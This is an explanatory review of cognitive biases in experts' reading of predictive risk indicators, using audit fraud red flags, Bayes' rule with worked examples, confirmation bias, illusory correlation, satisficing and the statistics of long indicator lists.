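# Cognitive biases in expert interpretation of predictive risk indicators

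## What a risk indicator can tell an expert

A risk indicator is an observable sign that people take as evidence that a future harm is more or less likely. Doctors, intelligence analysts, parole boards and child protection workers interpret such signs in their work. Cognitive biases are errors of interpretation that go in the same direction from case to case, unlike random errors, which tend to cancel out. In *Individual Reasoning*, a review for intelligence analysts, Spellman (2011) reported that most known reasoning errors appear in experts as well as novices and are hard to correct.

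Calling a reading biased requires a correct reading to compare it with. Calculating the correct reading of a single indicator takes three numbers and one line of arithmetic.

### The auditor's list

Auditing is a convenient example because its risk indicators are written down. *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, 2025) sets out what auditors must do about fraud when auditing accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. The board calls the indicators "fraud risk factors", which are events or conditions that point to a pressure to commit fraud, an opportunity for it, or an attitude that would excuse it. An appendix gives dozens of examples, such as a company reporting growing earnings while cash keeps draining out, holding bank accounts in a tax haven for no clear business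 reason, or repeatedly losing senior managers and lawyers.

The board writes that the listed factors "have often been present in circumstances where frauds have occurred", but warns that some also appear in companies where the conditions pose no risk of fraud. The first remark concerns how often a sign appears when there is fraud, and the second concerns how often it appears when there is none. An auditor needs to know both, as well as how common fraud is. The appendix gives no figures for any of the three.

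The base rate is how often the harm occurs in the whole group under assessment. Diagnosticity is how much more often the indicator appears in cases that end in harm than in cases that do not. It is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of harmful cases that show the indicator divided by the share of harmless cases that show it. An indicator with a likelihood ratio of 1 does not help predict harm, however sinister it looks. A false alarm (many researchers write "false positive") is a case where the indicator is present but no harm follows, and a miss is a case where harm occurs without the indicator.

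Popular indicators can be poor at distinguishing risky cases from safe ones. Brazel, Jones and Lian surveyed 30 audit professionals about the benchmarks they use to spot suspicious accounts, according to *Study IDs Best ‘Red Flags’ Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud*, a news release from Brazel's university, NC State. They then tested the benchmarks on 429 fraud cases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had documented between 1994 and 2014, and on public companies without fraud. The two most common benchmarks used only the company's own financial statements, for example by comparing this year's revenue with last year's. Neither was a good indicator, and at times they did not work at all. The best benchmark was the gap between a company's revenue growth and its industry's. Fraud firms outgrew their peers by an average of 17.2%, compared with 4.8% for other firms, according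 to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, yet only 40% of the surveyed auditors used industry data.

Two averages alone don't give a likelihood ratio. Someone also has to pick a cut-off, say growth 15 points above the industry, and count how many fraudulent and honest firms exceed it. Lowering the cut-off reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. As long as some honest companies grow faster than some fraudulent ones, no cut-off eliminates both kinds of error.

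### One indicator through Bayes' rule

In an invented example, the harm occurs in 1% of cases. The indicator appears in 60% of the harmful cases and 10% of the harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 10, or 6. How worried should an expert be on seeing the indicator?

Bayes' rule gives the answer. It is easiest in the odds form that Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, used for their experiments:

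odds after seeing the sign = odds before seeing it × likelihood ratio

The odds before seeing the indicator are the base rate in another form, 1 harmful case to 99 harmless ones. Multiplying by 6 gives odds of 6 to 99, which is a probability of 6 / (6 + 99), or about 5.7%.

Many people find this hard to believe until they see it as counts. Here are 10,000 cases with the same rates:

| | Harm follows | No harm follows | Total |
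|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator present | 60 | 990 | 1,050 |
| Indicator absent | 40 | 8,910 | 8,950 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,050 cases with the sign, 60 end in harm, which is again 5.7%. The other 990 are false alarms, between 16 and 17 for each true one. The sign appears six times as often in harmful cases, but harmless cases are so much more common that a tenth of them far outnumber more than half of the harmful ones. An expert who finds no sign can lower the risk from 1% to about 0.4%, but the sign misses 40 harmful cases, which are 40% of the total.

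An expert can easily mistake the 60% for the 5.7%. Knowing that a sign was present in 60% of past frauds is not enough to tell how likely fraud is at the company they are examining.

Everything here leans on the base rate, and base rates are harder to come by than the example suggests. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, looked at large US public companies between 1997 and 2005. Depending on the measure, between 1% and 4% of firms were committing a fraud that later came to light. For accounting restatements, where a company has to correct its published figures, the share was 13%. Those are only the cases somebody caught. To estimate the rest, they used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, after which its former clients came under intense scrutiny. Comparing what surfaced at those clients with what surfaced elsewhere, they estimated that only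 about a third of frauds come to light in normal times. That puts securities fraud at 10% of large companies in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. If the harm is any misreporting beyond clerical error, their figure is 41%. (The frauds are alleged ones, because the companies settled before any verdict.)

In the example, where the likelihood ratio is 6, the 10% base rate gives a probability of 40%, and the 41% base rate gives 81%. The same sign can therefore mean that harm is probably absent or probably present, depending on what the reader counts as harm. These figures are not estimates for actual companies, because in practice the likelihood ratio would also change as the definition widened.

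Hidden harm also distorts measured diagnosticity. Suppose 10% of firms commit fraud, a third of them get caught, and the sign appears in 60% of frauds, caught or not, and in 10% of honest firms. A researcher who counts the uncaught frauds as honest firms will measure a likelihood ratio of about 4.5 instead of the true 6. Any study that compares known frauds with all other firms has some version of this problem, including the work on auditors' benchmarks.

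### When a reading counts as wrong

An expert misreads a risk indicator when their judgement departs from what the base rate and the indicator's diagnosticity together support. But for most real indicators, nobody knows the likelihood ratio, which measures diagnosticity, so it seems impossible to say that any particular judgement is wrong.

Kahneman and Tversky gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely it was that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. They told one group of 85 people that the sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group of 86, who read the same sketches, that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Each sketch has the same likelihood ratio for both groups, so the ratio cancels out when their odds are compared and doesn't need to be known. Only the base rates differ, so by Bayes' rule the odds that a sketch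 describes an engineer should be (70/30)², or about 5.44, times as high in the second group as in the first. If people in the first group say 50%, people in the second should say about 84%.

The average answers were 50% and 55%. People understood the base rate, since they answered 30% and 70% when given no sketch. But when they read a sketch written to contain nothing relevant to the man's profession, the median answer in both groups was 50%. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, concluded that people use base rates properly when they have no evidence and ignore them when they have worthless evidence. Guessing strangers' jobs is very different from reading an audit file, so the experiment is more useful for showing how to catch the error than for measuring how often professionals make it.

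People can also react too little to good evidence. Tversky and Kahneman noted that in problems about coloured balls drawn from urns, people's odds are far less extreme than the correct ones. Describing people as overreacting to warning signs is therefore inadequate, and the causes of overreaction and underreaction need separate treatment.

Another test, calibration, compares stated confidence with the actual rate of being right across many judgements. A forecaster who says "90%" a hundred times should be right about ninety times, and Spellman reports that people typically fall short of that. Calibration is necessary but not sufficient. An auditor who assigned a 1% risk to every case in the table would be perfectly calibrated, but the scores would be useless because they wouldn't distinguish one case from another.

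It is therefore hard to fault an expert's judgement on the basis of one outcome. Suppose an auditor sees the indicator, puts the risk of fraud at 6%, and does the amount of extra checking that a 6% risk deserves. If a fraud comes to light the next year, the judgement may still have been exactly right, because harm follows in about one of every 17 or 18 cases with this indicator. Twenty frauds in a hundred such cases would be good evidence that 6% was too low, but one fraud is hardly any evidence. Likewise, a year in which no fraud comes to light does not vindicate an auditor who ignored the indicator.

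People find it very hard to judge this way. In the hindsight experiments that Spellman describes, participants read about the prelude to an obscure battle between the British and the Gurkhas. Some were told who had won and then asked to disregard it, but they still tended to rate the outcome they had been told as the one to expect. Superiors in audit firms similarly reward junior staff who pursue an inconsistency and find a misstatement, and mark them down when the inconsistency has an innocent explanation, according to a research summary from IFAC, the international accountants' federation. This happens even when the superior approved the extra work beforehand. *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern and tried to mitigate it, without success. On the table's figures, a junior who investigates every instance of the sign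 will find nothing 94% of the time, so a firm that penalises each of those results is teaching its staff to ignore the sign.

### Three ways to get from signs to a judgement

Real cases come with many indicators, and somebody or something has to combine them. (Bayes' rule extends to several signs by further multiplication, provided they do not overlap, which they usually do.)

The oldest method is unaided opinion. The expert notices whatever seems important in the case, weighs it by feel and reaches a view. They can consider any fact, even one that no checklist includes, but there is very little to check afterwards unless they wrote down a probability.

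In structured professional judgement, the expert rates each factor on a list and then forms an overall opinion without a fixed formula. The audit standard is similar. The IAASB supplies example factors, lets auditors add their own, and leaves it to "professional judgment" to decide whether the factors amount to a real risk. It suggests considering how many factors relate to the same account, but it provides no scoring system or threshold.

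An actuarial scale removes the discretion from that last step, because it turns fixed items into a risk score by a fixed rule. Chang, at National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan, developed a decision aid from the risk factors in an older American audit standard, using 45 audits with fraud and 206 without. A predictive model works similarly. It is a statistical or machine-learning system that outputs a probability, score or class for a future or unseen outcome, often from far more inputs than a person could rate by hand. With a fixed rule, the same inputs always give the same score, so anyone with outcome data can work out how often the rule errs. But a fact outside the inputs has no effect on the score, however important it is.

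All of these methods involve human judgement, though at different points. Even when a score is fully automatic, people chose its items and the outcome it predicts, and someone decides what to do when the score is high.

### A score still needs a reader

For the person who receives it, a model's score is another indicator, like the indicators used to compute it, rather than the answer. It has a likelihood ratio, and it produces false alarms and misses.

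Some risk indicators produce many false alarms for each real case they flag. In *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, Beneish and Vorst compared seven models that predict corporate fraud and found that even the best gave more than 100 false alarms for every fraud they correctly flagged, so a flagged company is less than 1% likely to be a fraud. They judged all seven models too costly for auditors, but several worth using for regulators, whose false alarm costs are limited because they can open only so many investigations. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged case is real, but how an expert should act on it depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed case would do them.

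The expert also has to know what kind of number the score is. If it is a calibrated probability for the population at hand, it already includes the base rate, and lowering it because the harm is rare would count the base rate twice. If it is a rank or a bare "high risk" label, the expert has to get the base rate from another source. A score can also be a probability that reflects the wrong base rate, because developers often build models on samples with a high share of harmful cases so that the models have enough examples to learn from. In Chang's sample, for example, 18% of the audits involved fraud. If a model fitted to such a sample without any correction gives a company a 50% probability of fraud, the right figure in a population with a 1% fraud rate is about 4.4%.

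Readers respond to a tool's record. In an experiment with practising auditors, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) found less scepticism towards a data analytic tool's red flags when the tool had a higher rate of false alarms, meaning that the auditors were less inclined to treat a flag as a sign of trouble. Some of that response is correct, since more false alarms make a flag less diagnostic and it deserves less weight. But lower scepticism alone does not show whether the auditors discounted the flags by the right amount.

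Other differences in how experts read an indicator are harder to defend. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) describes an experiment in which Li, Gold, Brazel and Leiby gave 173 auditors a scenario where a data test turned up one stretch of sales figures that did not fit the rest, a possible sign of fraud. Among auditors whose scenario had them developing the test themselves, 54% called for more work and took the matter to their boss or to the company's management. Among those who had inherited the test from someone else, 26% did, rising to 34% when a memo explained how the test was developed. The auditors were responding to a written scenario, not working on a live audit, but the red flag was identical in every version. Even if an auditor has good reason to trust an unfamiliar tool less, that is a reason to ask more questions about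 the flag, and the auditors with the inherited test did so less often.

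## Theories of why experts misread indicators

The auditors who inherited a data test and those who developed it reacted differently to an identical red flag, so the flag's diagnosticity cannot explain the difference. In explaining such misreadings, some psychologists emphasise loyalty to an existing belief, some the habit of seeing connections that seem natural, and others the limits of human time and memory. None of these explanations alone shows why the errors persist after decades of practice, a question that a separate body of work addresses.

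### The forms of confirmation bias

Confirmation bias means seeking, interpreting or weighing evidence in ways that favour a hypothesis one already holds. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, reserved the term for selectivity that people are unaware of, which excludes a prosecutor who deliberately presents one side of a case. He also concluded that the bias appears even when people have no stake in the answer, so wishful thinking cannot be the only cause.

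Confirmation bias can affect how people search for evidence. In a 1960 study, the British psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other triples, and he would tell them whether each one fitted. People typically guessed something like "successive even numbers" and tested it with more successive even numbers. The rule was any three increasing numbers, so all of these triples fitted, and many people became confident in a wrong rule. They could have discovered the mistake only by testing a triple they expected to fail, such as 2-4-7.

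An auditor can make the same mistake. If she believes that fraud happens at companies with bank accounts in tax havens, and examines only those companies, she may find many cases of fraud without learning that companies without such accounts commit it just as often.

Critics dispute whether Wason's participants were seeking confirmation. Wetherick pointed out that someone who proposes 3-5-7 may be trying to rule out "even numbers", and an observer can't tell without knowing what the person had in mind. Wason replied with further data in which many participants showed no grasp of falsification. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989) reported that undergraduates consistently tried to disconfirm hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but used a different strategy when they also had to come up with them. If that holds for professionals, an expert may try harder to disprove a colleague's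 suspicion than her own.

Another form, which psychologists call pseudodiagnosticity, is judging a sign by how well it fits the favoured hypothesis without considering how well it fits the alternatives. Suppose 90% of fraudulent companies have a domineering chief executive, and so do 90% of honest ones. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the sign doesn't help distinguish the two. A sign found in 20% of fraudulent companies and 1% of honest ones has a likelihood ratio of 20, but someone who looks only at the fraudulent companies will choose the first sign because it is more common among them. In experiments that Nickerson describes, people guessed the mix of coloured beads in a bag, and drawing a bead could make them more confident even when that colour was equally likely under the rival guess.

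People also read ambiguous signs as support for what they already believe. Darley and Gross showed two groups the same video of a child taking an academic test. Viewers who believed she came from a well-off background rated her abilities above her grade level, and those who believed she came from a poor one rated them below it. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) distinguished two possible errors in such cases. A person may mistake contrary evidence for favourable evidence, or may recognise it as contrary but give it too little weight. Asking experts to label each item "for" or "against" would expose the first error but might not correct the second.

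Finally, people revise a belief too little when the support for it weakens or disappears. Peterson and DuCharme had people watch 60 draws of coloured chips and judge which of two urns the chips came from. The first 30 draws favoured one urn and the next 30 favoured the other, so the evidence ended exactly even. People still tended to favour the first urn.

An experiment by Ross and colleagues went further and removed the evidence altogether. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenters told some that they were doing far better than average and others that they were doing far worse. The experimenters then admitted that they had fixed the scores in advance, but participants given good scores still rated their own ability higher than those given bad scores. One explanation Nickerson gives is that people look for further support once they have formed a belief,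 and they still have that support after the original evidence is discredited. An intelligence analyst who learns that a source invented his story may therefore stay almost as worried as before, and sincerely cite other evidence. But if she looked for that evidence only because of the story, and only in places the story suggested, it is weaker support than it seems.

### When a positive test is the right test

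The best-known defence of looking for confirmation is *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987). Klayman and Ha argued that much of what psychologists had labelled confirmation bias is a "positive test strategy", in which people examine cases where they expect to find what they are looking for, or where they know it occurred. A positive test can prove the tester wrong, and under common conditions it is the test most likely to do so, so using this strategy is different from avoiding bad news.

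Their argument is arithmetic. Take 10,000 companies, of which 100 are frauds, and a hypothesis about warning signs that flags 100 companies. Say 60 of the flagged companies are frauds. The hypothesis then makes 40 false alarms, and it also misses 40 frauds. These two numbers must be equal whenever the hypothesis flags as many companies as there are frauds. But the 40 false alarms are among 100 flagged companies, and the 40 misses are among 9,900 unflagged ones. An auditor who examines a flagged company has a 40% chance of finding an error in her hypothesis, while one who examines an unflagged company has a chance of about 0.4%. In general, for a hypothesis of the right size,

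chance that a positive test finds an error ÷ chance that a negative test finds one = (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate

With a 1% base rate, the ratio is 99. Most harms that experts watch for are rare, so checking cases where the hypothesis predicts harm is usually the efficient way to find out that it is wrong. Wason's task was an exception because his rule covered everything that people's guesses covered and more, so testing examples that fit a guess could never disprove it.

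The two kinds of error need different searches, however. Checking flagged companies reveals false alarms. The efficient way to find misses is to check whether known cases of the harm showed the sign, which is the other half of the positive test strategy. In the example, 40 of the 100 frauds would lack it. An expert who checks only known cases, such as by compiling a list of warning signs from past scandals, learns nothing about how many honest companies show the same signs.

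In Spellman's example, an intelligence analyst suspects that a country is developing every type of weapon of mass destruction and searches for evidence of each. She finds signs of enhanced biological research but none of nuclear work. Although she was looking for support, the results undermine her broad theory. She can narrow it, but she might instead decide that the country has hidden the other programs.

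This defence justifies the choice of where to look, but not explaining away what is found there. It also depends on which errors matter. Klayman and Ha note that with a serious communicable disease, missing a case is worse than treating someone unnecessarily, so the emphasis should be on checking people who tested negative, even though most of those checks will find nothing. Failing to flag a child who later dies is the same kind of error as missing a case of disease.

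Klayman and Ha also reinterpreted experiments in which Snyder and Swann asked people to find out whether someone was an extrovert. Many chose questions like "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?", which introverts and extroverts answer in much the same way. Klayman and Ha fault the question because it isn't diagnostic, meaning that the answer doesn't help tell the two apart. They consider it harmless that the question looks for extroversion. In later studies, people who had better questions available mostly chose reasonably diagnostic ones, though still ones to which "yes" would support the hypothesis. Such questions are still a problem for professional interviewers, since interviewees tend to go along with whatever the questioner seems to assume, according to evidence Nickerson cites.

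### Seeing links that are not there

Pattern-seeking is the tendency to see a meaningful relation among signs that are unrelated or only coincide. In Spellman's example, people think that the coin-toss sequence heads-tails-tails-heads-tails-heads is more likely than three heads followed by three tails, although the two are equally likely. Random sequences contain longer runs than people expect, so a chance cluster of fires or train crashes can look deliberate.

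The classic experiments on experts concern psychological tests. Chapman and Chapman's essay *Test results are what you think they are* (Cambridge University Press, online 2013) reports that clinicians almost always used such tests when deciding whether a patient was a suicide or homicide risk. One of the most popular was the Draw-a-Person test, in which clinicians look for signs of personality in a patient's drawings of people. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) describes how the Chapmans investigated this test in 1967.

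The Chapmans first asked clinical psychologists which features of a drawing went with which symptoms. The clinicians largely agreed with each other: 91% said that unusual eyes indicated suspiciousness, and 82% said that a large or emphasised head indicated intelligence. Many earlier studies had contradicted these links. The Chapmans then gave students a set of drawings, each with two statements about the person who had supposedly drawn it, for example that he was suspicious of other people or worried about his manliness. They paired drawings and statements so that no feature appeared more often with one symptom than with another. After studying the material, the students reported seeing the same links in it that the clinicians had reported, including the one between eyes and suspiciousness.

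In 1969 the Chapmans got the same result with the Rorschach inkblot test and supposed signs of homosexuality, which American psychiatry then classed as a disorder. Most clinicians named responses such as references to feminine clothing as signs. Students named the same responses after seeing a set of responses and descriptions that had no statistical relation to each other.

The clinicians reported what they already believed and did not look at the rigged drawings, while the students showed that such a belief can form without any real link. Even so, if people with no experience reach the experts' conclusions from meaningless data, then agreement among experts does not prove that experience taught them anything. Dowling and Graham (1976) tested people with some training, using scales from the MMPI, a widely used personality questionnaire, and statements about behaviour that had no real tie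 to any one scale. Undergraduates saw false links for six of the ten statements, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire saw them for nine. The course may have given the graduate students more associations to project onto the data, although one course is much less training than a clinician gets over a career.

Researchers have found similar effects elsewhere. In *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, King and Koehler (2000) randomly paired handwriting samples with invented personality profiles to study why people keep believing in handwriting analysis. In another study, *School psychologists' diagnoses of learning disabilities* (1995), nationally certified school psychologists received case files containing relevant and irrelevant information and tended to base their diagnoses on false beliefs.

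Experts can keep believing in a false link after seeing real cases partly because, according to Watts and colleagues, people attend mainly to cases where the sign and the outcome occur together. In a hypothetical clinic with 100 patients, 80 are suspicious of others, and half of the suspicious patients and half of the rest draw odd eyes. The sign therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. A clinician who remembers the matches will still have 40 confirming cases to recall, compared with 10 patients who drew odd eyes but were not suspicious. The belief seems to hold up four times out of five, but only because the base rate of suspiciousness in the clinic is 80%.

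The science writer Michael Shermer argues that evolution favoured pattern-seeking because mistaking a branch for a snake does little harm, while the reverse may be fatal. Foster and Kokko reached a similar conclusion with an evolutionary model. This is a good reason to act on weak signs when a miss would be terrible, but not to believe that the harm is probable. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead asked physicians at a walk-in clinic to estimate each patient's probability of pneumonia. Of the patients they put at 80% to 90%, only about 20% had pneumonia on X-ray. A strong preference for false alarms cannot explain the inflated estimates, because when physicians rated how good or bad each outcome would be, they rated the two kinds of wrong diagnosis about equally.

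### Stopping at the first adequate account

Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, argued that people have limited time, attention, memory and computation, and so can't compare every possibility. He called this bounded rationality. Instead, they set a standard for what is good enough and take the first option that meets it, which Simon called satisficing. On this view, an auditor who finds that a growing company is losing cash thinks of an explanation (perhaps the company is building up stock), sees that it fits, and moves on to the next item. She can be wrong even if she favours no belief about the company, because the first explanation that occurs to her may not be the right one.

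Satisficing can work very well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) recount that Klein's team expected fire commanders to choose between two plans, but found that they usually considered only one. A commander recognised the type of fire, thought of the plan that went with it, and imagined carrying it out. If the plan seemed workable, he used it. Otherwise, he modified it or tried the next. Simon described skilled intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". How well the method works depends on the memories that supply the first option. Nickerson reports that doctors form one or a few hypotheses very early in a consultation, and that in some studies a common cause of wrong diagnoses was that the doctor never thought of the right one.

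Limited capacity also leads people to simplify the evidence. Often an expert has only a report of an indicator, and the report may be wrong. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, reported that people tend to settle on a best guess in this situation and then reason as if it were certain. This can cause large errors. The invented sign from earlier appears in 60% of harmful cases and 10% of harmless ones. If the person reporting on it is right 80% of the time, they will report it as present in 56% of harmful cases (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) and 26% of harmless ones (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2). The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to about 2.2. An expert who treats the report as fact will overreact to it, even with no bias towards finding harm.

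People underreact to other evidence, as the urn problems showed. Griffin and Tversky proposed that people attend first to how striking the evidence is and then adjust too little for how reliable it is. They would therefore overreact to a vivid tip from a poor source and underreact to a slight but consistent drift across thousands of transactions. Unlike the theory that people are alarmist, this one predicts errors in both directions and specifies where to expect each.

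The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects to treating simple strategies as second best. He argues that a rule that ignores information can predict better than one that uses all of it. One of his rules, "take the best", decides which of two companies is the likelier fraud by checking the most valid cue first. If the companies differ on that cue, the rule gives an answer and the search stops. Otherwise it goes on to the next cue. The case for such rules comes from a standard result in statistics:

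expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Statistical bias, which is different from cognitive bias, is how far a method's predictions are off on average. Variance is how much those predictions would change if the method were built from a different sample of past cases. A complicated rule can have low bias, but when there are few past cases, its weights partly reflect accidents of the sample, so its variance is high. A simple rule adds some bias but may reduce variance by more. Gigerenzer holds that a strategy is rational when it suits its environment, and that simple rules suit environments where data are scarce and the future is uncertain.

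This supports simple rules more than it supports experts who use few cues. "Take the best" always checks cues in order of validity, while a busy professional may stop at whichever cue came first. Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and built a statistical model of how each clinician weighted the scales. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A model copies a clinician's systematic errors as well as their knowledge, so its advantage must come from consistency, as Kahneman and Klein argue.

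### Why experience may not correct the error

Experts may not learn which signs to trust, even after seeing a great many cases. Einhorn and Hogarth (1978) explained why with an example that Klayman and Ha retell. A university panel admits the applicants it expects to do well. It can follow their progress, but the rejected applicants go elsewhere, and the rejection itself affects what becomes of them. To test its judgement properly, the panel would have to admit some people it expects to fail. Suppose 80% of all applicants would succeed if admitted. A panel that chose at random would see about 80% of its choices succeed, and would probably conclude that its judgement was good.

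Experts who act on risk indicators have the same problem. When a child protection worker has a child removed from home, nobody finds out what would have happened if the child had stayed, so a correct warning and a false alarm can look identical afterwards. An auditor who clears a fraudulent company gets no correction if the fraud is never discovered, and by the estimate in the previous section, about two-thirds of frauds never are.

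Acting on a prediction can cause the predicted outcome. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls settings with such misleading feedback "wicked" environments.

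To learn from even accurate feedback, experts must remember what they predicted. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which people, recalling their earlier predictions, overestimated the probabilities they had given to events that later happened. An expert who does this can't learn from some of her errors because she doesn't remember making them.

Kahneman, known for showing the flaws of intuition, and Klein, known for admiring it, expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both hold that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning stable links between observable signs and what follows, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back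 positive. Some of the signs they used were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

Many professions that rely on risk indicators meet these conditions less well. Shanteau's 1992 review of expertise, which Kahneman and Klein cite, listed livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts among the professionals who perform well, and court judges, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts among those who perform poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the normal case. Their example is an auditor who is expert with hard data such as accounts receivable but much less so with indications of fraud. The example comes from a personal communication from Shanteau, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the feedback argument because accounts usually get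 settled and many frauds stay hidden.

An expert cannot easily tell from her own confidence which kind of task she is doing. Kahneman and Klein write that confidence often depends on how well the pieces of information agree with each other, whatever their quality. An expert may therefore feel confident because several weak signs agree, even if they all come from the same rumour. As a young psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He was sure that he could see how each candidate would turn out, and he still felt sure after the training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

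### Telling the theories apart

These accounts overlap, and some psychologists doubt that they are separate. Nickerson treats the Chapmans' results as an example of confirmation bias, since the students found what they expected. *Selective hypothesis testing* (Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues, 1998) suggests that a single process, testing hypotheses selectively, may produce a wide range of biases. But the theories make different predictions, which an experimenter could check by giving many auditors the same company file.

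Confirmation bias predicts that auditors will read the same pages differently if half are told beforehand that a colleague suspects fraud and half that a colleague has cleared the company. Pattern-seeking of the kind the Chapmans described predicts that auditors will make the same mistakes as each other without such prompting, and that novices will make them too. Satisficing predicts that the order of the pages and the time allowed will affect auditors' readings, even if they have no prior view and no stereotype to apply. More time should help these auditors, whereas an auditor with a favoured hypothesis might spend it collecting more support.

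The feedback argument predicts that auditors who learned how their past cases turned out, including the ones they cleared, will read the file better than colleagues with equally long careers who never found out. It also predicts that the same auditor will be good at reading some parts of the file and bad at others.

Existing results do not always separate the theories this clearly. People who favoured the urn suggested by the first 30 draws may have discounted the next 30 because of what they already believed, or they may have made up their minds and stopped paying attention. Asking them what the later draws were would help show which happened.

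## The statistics of choosing indicators and lengthening the list

An expert with none of these biases could still misread a long list of indicators. Three matches can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on the list's length, how much its items overlap and how they were chosen. These problems are arithmetical, so they affect a computer's output as much as a person's judgement.

### Counting hits on a list of twenty

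An invented list has 20 indicators, each present in 10% of harmless cases and 30% of harmful ones, so each has a likelihood ratio of 3. The indicators are independent within each group, meaning that the presence of one does not make any other more or less likely. The base rate of harm is 1%.

The chance that a harmless case shows none of the 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so 88% of harmless cases show at least one. An expert who goes through the whole list looking for something worrying will nearly always find it. Requiring three hits still lets through a third of the harmless cases:

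chance of at least 3 = 1 − 0.9²⁰ − (20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹) − (190 × 0.1² × 0.9¹⁸) ≈ 0.32

The subtracted terms are the chances of no hits, exactly one and exactly two (there are 190 ways to pick two indicators from 20). The same calculation for other thresholds, and for harmful cases, gives this:

| Indicators present | Harmless cases | Harmful cases | Risk, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 88% | 99.9% | 1.1% |
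| At least 3 | 32% | 96% | 2.9% |
| At least 6 | 1.1% | 58% | 34% |

For three or more hits, the likelihood ratio is 96 divided by 32, or about 3, and Bayes' rule turns a 1% risk into 2.9%. An expert who looked for only one indicator and found it would reach the same figure.

Exactly three hits should lower the risk to about 0.4%, because harmless cases average two hits and harmful ones average six. The 17 absent indicators outweigh the three that are present, so an expert who reports only "three warning signs" leaves out the stronger evidence.

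The length of the list matters just as much. With five such indicators, three or more hits would mean a risk of 16%, but with 40 the risk would be only 1.3%. An organisation that keeps adding indicators without raising its threshold will get more alerts, and the risk indicated by an alert will fall.

A longer list can still be better if the threshold rises with it. A threshold of three on the five-item list flags 0.9% of harmless cases, and a threshold of six on the 20-item list flags a similar 1.1%. But the short list catches only 16% of the harmful cases, while the long one catches 58%. This improvement assumes that the indicators are independent and that each is three times as common in harmful cases as in harmless ones, and real lists often fail to meet either condition.

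### Indicators that overlap

Suppose four of the 20 indicators always appear together because they have a single cause. For example, a boardroom quarrel makes the finance director resign, the company's lawyer leave, the accounts come out late and the share price fall. An auditor who treats these as separate evidence multiplies four likelihood ratios of 3 to get 81, and puts the risk at 45%. But together they are only one piece of evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 3, which puts the risk at 2.9%. An intelligence analyst makes the same mistake by treating four reports that trace back to one informant as independent.

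Two good indicators will tend to be correlated in the population as a whole because both are more common in harmful cases. Double counting becomes a danger when they are still correlated among the harmless cases alone or among the harmful cases alone.

Overlap is usually partial, and even partial overlap quickly uses up the benefit of adding more indicators. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), gives a formula for this. If M indicators each have a correlation of v with the outcome, and an average correlation of r with each other, then

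correlation of their average with the outcome = v × √(M / (1 + (M − 1) × r))

Suppose each indicator has a weak correlation of 0.2 with the outcome. If the indicators are uncorrelated with each other, the average of five correlates 0.45 with the outcome, and the average of 20 correlates 0.89. If their average correlation with each other is 0.5, the figures are 0.26 and 0.28, so the last 15 indicators add almost nothing to the prediction. Adding more indicators of this kind can't raise the correlation above 0.283.

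Overlap can also change what a score measures. Dawes describes how two researchers helped Denver choose a police bullet by having ballistics experts rate each candidate for stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The two risk ratings were almost the same measurement, since both depended on how far the bullet penetrated. Giving all three ratings equal weight therefore counted penetration about twice. The city may have wanted this, but anyone who adds up a list of indicators should know when they are counting something twice.

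### Indicators taken from known disasters

The other assumption was that each indicator is more common in harmful cases. People often draw up lists by noting what past attacks, frauds or deaths had in common, which gives only half of the likelihood ratio. According to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, few studies compare how common the accepted risk factors for extremism are among extremists and in the general population, so it is hard to know how reliable those factors are.

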